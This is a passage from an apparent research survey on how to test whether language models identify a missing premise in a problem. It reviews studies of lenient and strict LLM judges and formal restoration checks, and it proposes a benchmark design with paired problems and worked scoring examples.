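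Other work on grading proofs has also found judges too lenient. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that LLM judges of university-level proofs tended not to give a zero to anything mathematically coherent. They rewarded invented proofs of impossible theorems and penalized solvers who corrected a false premise, the opposite of what a missing-premise test needs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader without supporting material overrated the weakest proofs by 1.7 points on average, on a scale where the best proofs scored 5 to 7. But the study's own grader sometimes deducted far too many points when a proof omitted a trivial step.

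### Whether models recognize an incomplete justification

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, June 2026) tested ten models on a task close to this one. Each model answered a question correctly but left a key step out of its explanation, as the prompt instructed. It then saw the question and its own answer and had to say whether the explanation was incomplete.

The models answered yes 46% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance. Their chance-corrected agreement was −0.08. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered yes only 23% of the time. The models did much better in three similar tests, where their verdicts matched what they had been prompted to write 83% of the time when both the answer and the explanation were meant to be right, 79% when only the explanation was meant to be wrong, and 90% when both were meant to be wrong.

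The study did not check that each explanation really had a gap, so its results don't show that models miss half of all gaps. Even the example in its prompt has no gap. The question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the supposedly incomplete explanation is that only 11 isn't divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that one would also have to rule out divisibility by 5, but any whole number between 4 and 24 that isn't divisible by 2 or 3 is prime. A model that called this explanation complete would be right, but the test would count it as inconsistent.

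Another example looks more like gap-filling. GPT-5 diagnosed a 13-year-old's knee pain as osteochondritis dissecans, a bone and cartilage disorder, without mentioning the revealing scan described in the question, then judged its explanation complete. Because it had the question in front of it, it may have read the scan into the explanation, as the judges read Rule 5 into the proof. Or it may have treated the symptoms as sufficient evidence. Researchers could measure how often models miss real gaps by removing a verified step from explanations that someone else wrote.

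The study also gives a reason not to trust a judge just because it is self-consistent. Models that were more self-consistent overall tended to repeat more of the mistakes that physicians had identified, although self-consistency did not predict which medical topics a given model would get wrong.

### Giving the judge less to decide

A judge's reliability depends on what it has to decide. In *XYBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people at least 97.5% of the time on whether a reply contained a solution, but only 85% to 93% of the time on whether it identified the user's misconception. The judge in *AmbiSteer* (2026) identified replies that asked for clarification or listed possible answers, and it agreed with people on 89% to 91% of them. The high agreement in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* was also only about the type of response. Agreement was 84% in *Clarify or Answer* (2026), where the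 judge assessed the quality of the clarifying questions.

An LLM judge can be stricter than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge of legal answers rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. It sometimes marked an answer wrong because it was not specific enough, even though it was consistent with the facts. Such strictness would be useful in grading missing premises if the judge rejected vague replies, but not if it also rejected good replies that used unfamiliar words.

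One simple improvement is to tell the judge what is missing. Huang and colleagues gave the CRITIC-math judge the recorded reason each problem was incomplete, to help it decide whether a model's reasoning had noticed the gap. Trinh and colleagues gave the HiL-Bench judge a fuller entry for each gap, with a description, the exact resolution and a variety of questions an agent might ask about it. They added more phrasings for tasks where the judge missed too many valid questions. According to human labels, 97% of the questions the judge accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

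### Formal checks that exclude empty answers

Researchers have added conditions to formal checks to keep out trivial answers. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of how models infer explanations, prompts models for a single missing fact that would make a statement provable. Some of its prompts don't allow the fact to be a rule, which excludes the bridging conditional, but a model could still answer with the statement itself. *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* had already pointed out this trivial solution. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) accepts a fact that makes the statement either provable or disprovable, so the model doesn't have to assume the statement is true.

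Formal tools can also detect irrelevant premises. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) uses a solver to find every premise that belongs to at least one minimal proof. This method would exclude the premise about the color of Ravi's train.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) removed steps from 200 algebraic proofs and accepted any replacement that a program could verify, even if it differed from the original. But when such a gap can be filled, the missing steps follow from the given equations, whereas a missing premise doesn't follow from anything stated.

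A restoration check puts the named premise back into the problem and tests whether the answer is now settled. People can do this by hand with Evee, a tool described in *Why Not?* (2023). When an expected conclusion doesn't follow from an ontology, Evee suggests statements that would yield it, and the user can add one and see the resulting proof. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024) automates a similar loop. When a proof fails, a language model proposes missing premises and the system tries again.

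### A proposed test

The following design combines parts of these studies, none of which has all of them. It suits problems where one missing fact settles the answer, such as "Ravi took the 9:10 train, which left on time, to a meeting that began at 9:30. From the station, he walked straight there in ten minutes. Did he miss the start?" He missed the start if the train arrived after 9:20, but the problem doesn't give the arrival time.

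1. Write each problem in two versions. The complete version gives the arrival time and serves as the answerable twin. For the incomplete version, a solver or an expert confirms that more than one answer is possible. A language model shouldn't do this alone, because about one in eighteen of the problems that the filter in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* passed as unanswerable did not deserve the label.
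2. Leave out some facts that don't matter. The problem could mention that Ravi had reserved a seat without saying in which carriage. A model that asks about everything absent will then ask about the carriage too.
3. Give no hint that anything is missing. The prompt contains only the problem, with no options and no invitation to ask, and the model sees the two versions in separate conversations. A second run with a hint like the one Liu and colleagues gave would show how often a model could name the fact once it knew to look for one.
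4. List the accepted facts in advance. The train's arrival time, the length of the journey and the time Ravi reached the meeting would all be enough. Each entry needs several phrasings, as in HiL-Bench.
5. Split each reply into single facts. The judge in *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, does this with agents' questions, so a message that asks for three values counts as three requests. One judge copies out the words that name each fact. Another, which doesn't see the problem, matches those words to the list, so it has less opportunity to fill in a fact that the model never named.
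6. Run a restoration check on any other fact the model names, since the list may be incomplete.

Let K be the stated facts, C the conclusion and v the fact that the model names. The fact passes the restoration check if, for every possible value a of v that is compatible with K, K and "v = a" together entail either C or not-C. In addition, K must not already give the value of v, and v must not mention the conclusion. The table applies all three conditions to some possible replies.

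| Fact named | Settles the answer for every value | Not already given | Doesn't mention the conclusion | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the train arrived | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How long the journey took | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the train broke down for an hour | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| When the meeting began | No | No | Yes | No |
| Which carriage Ravi sat in | No | Yes | Yes | No |
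| Whether taking the 9:10 made him miss the start | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If the train broke down for an hour, Ravi would have been late, but if it didn't, he could still have been late or on time. An ordinary entailment check would accept "the train broke down for an hour" as a premise because it tests only the case that gives the desired conclusion, in which the train did break down.

The last row is the bridging conditional in the form of a question, and it passes the restoration check. If the answer is yes, Ravi missed the start. If it is no, he took the train and was on time. Given the other facts, this question and "Did the train arrive after 9:20?" both have the same answer as the original question, so they can't be distinguished by logic alone, and the design needs the rule against mentioning the conclusion. The rule adapts one of Evee's methods, which uses only terms from a given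 vocabulary. A judge would still have to catch synonyms such as "Was he late?". The rule also makes the test unsuitable for arguments whose missing premise is a general principle, such as that the council should close any facility in a season when it loses money, because the principle has to mention what the council should do.

For mathematics and logic, a solver can try the possible values. For ordinary text, a person or another model can try values on both sides of the boundary, such as arrivals at 9:15 and 9:40. If a model does this, it should also be given the problem without the missing fact. If it answers anyway, it is probably assuming that fact itself, so its verdict when the named fact is added isn't evidence that the named fact was enough.

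A reply that names the arrival time should get credit whether it asks a question, abstains with a reason or gives a conditional answer. It should also get credit if it assumes a value for the arrival time, as long as the test separately records that the model went on to answer.

### Scoring two models

Suppose two models each receive 100 incomplete problems, and a clarifying question counts as an abstention. Model A abstains on 80 problems and names the right missing fact in 40 of them. Model B abstains on 60 and names the right one in 54. On the 100 answerable versions of the same problems, A needlessly abstains on 10 and B on 30.

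| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained on incomplete problems | 80% | 60% |
| Named the right fact | 40% | 54% |
| Named it when abstaining on an incomplete problem | 50% | 90% |
| Abstained or asked needlessly on twins | 10% | 30% |
| Named the right fact, as a share of all abstentions | 44% | 60% |

A is 20 points ahead of B on refusal rate but 14 points behind on naming rate. Results on the twins show that A is much better at telling complete problems from incomplete ones, although it often can't name what is missing.

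Which model is better overall depends on how annoying a needless question is. If a model earns 1 point for naming the right fact and loses w points for abstaining to ask a needless question, A scores 40 − 10w and B scores 54 − 30w, so B scores higher when w is below 0.7.

The test could instead give credit for a pair only if the model names the fact in one version and answers the other without a needless question. A would score between 30 and 40 and B between 24 and 54, depending on how often each asks a needless question in the pairs where it names the fact. If naming the fact and asking needless questions were unrelated, A would average 36 and B about 38. Separate averages for the two versions can't determine which model scores higher, so a benchmark should publish its results pair by pair.

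Grading errors could also change which model ranks higher. A judge as accurate as HiL-Bench's would lower both naming rates by about 6% and leave B ahead. A judge that fills in what an answer leaves out would help A more, because 40 of A's abstentions fail to name the right fact and only 6 of B's do. If the judge wrongly credited 41% of those abstentions, the models would tie.

A hundred problems is also a fairly small sample. If the two sets of results were independent, the 14-point difference in naming would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. Comparing the models problem by problem could narrow that margin.

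### What the test would still miss

The design only works for problems where people agree on what is missing, which excludes many ordinary arguments and even some mathematics problems. One problem in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* defines s(n) as the sum of the factors of n for positive integers n below 10, then asks for s(s(11)). Without the upper limit, as in the original version, the answer is 28. The benchmark treats 28 as an unsupported answer to the new version, but many readers would assume the definition also covers larger numbers. A high score on problems where people agree on what is missing doesn't show that a model could find the premise behind a political tweet.

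The restoration check is also too strict when several facts are missing. If a problem omits both the arrival time and the start of the meeting, a model whose only question is about the arrival time would fail, although that question is sensible. A better rule would give partial credit for any fact in a smallest set of facts that settles the answer, and report how many of the missing facts the model found.

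Recall matters because a score based only on the questions a model asked leaves out those it should have asked. Each shopping task in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) leaves out about seven details, such as a price limit. Agents with no limit on questions obtained only 31% of these details, and one of the limited agents asked better questions but obtained fewer details. Pursuing recall can also lower precision. In *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (2026), a final round of questions about a programming request found more of the gaps, but a smaller share of the questions addressed a real gap.

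Models may also have seen the test problems in training. A model that has memorized the complete version of Olivia's mathematics contest may answer 7 even though the scoring rule is missing, or may name the rule because it has memorized the original wording. Test-writers can change the numbers and check whether a model still gives the old answer. They can also write new problems, as Wu and colleagues do by generating a logical structure and having a language model turn it into a story. But new stories with the same structure may not help for long, because a model could learn which fact such problems usually omit. Test-writers would have to vary the omitted fact as well, so that the carriage is irrelevant in one problem and decisive in another.
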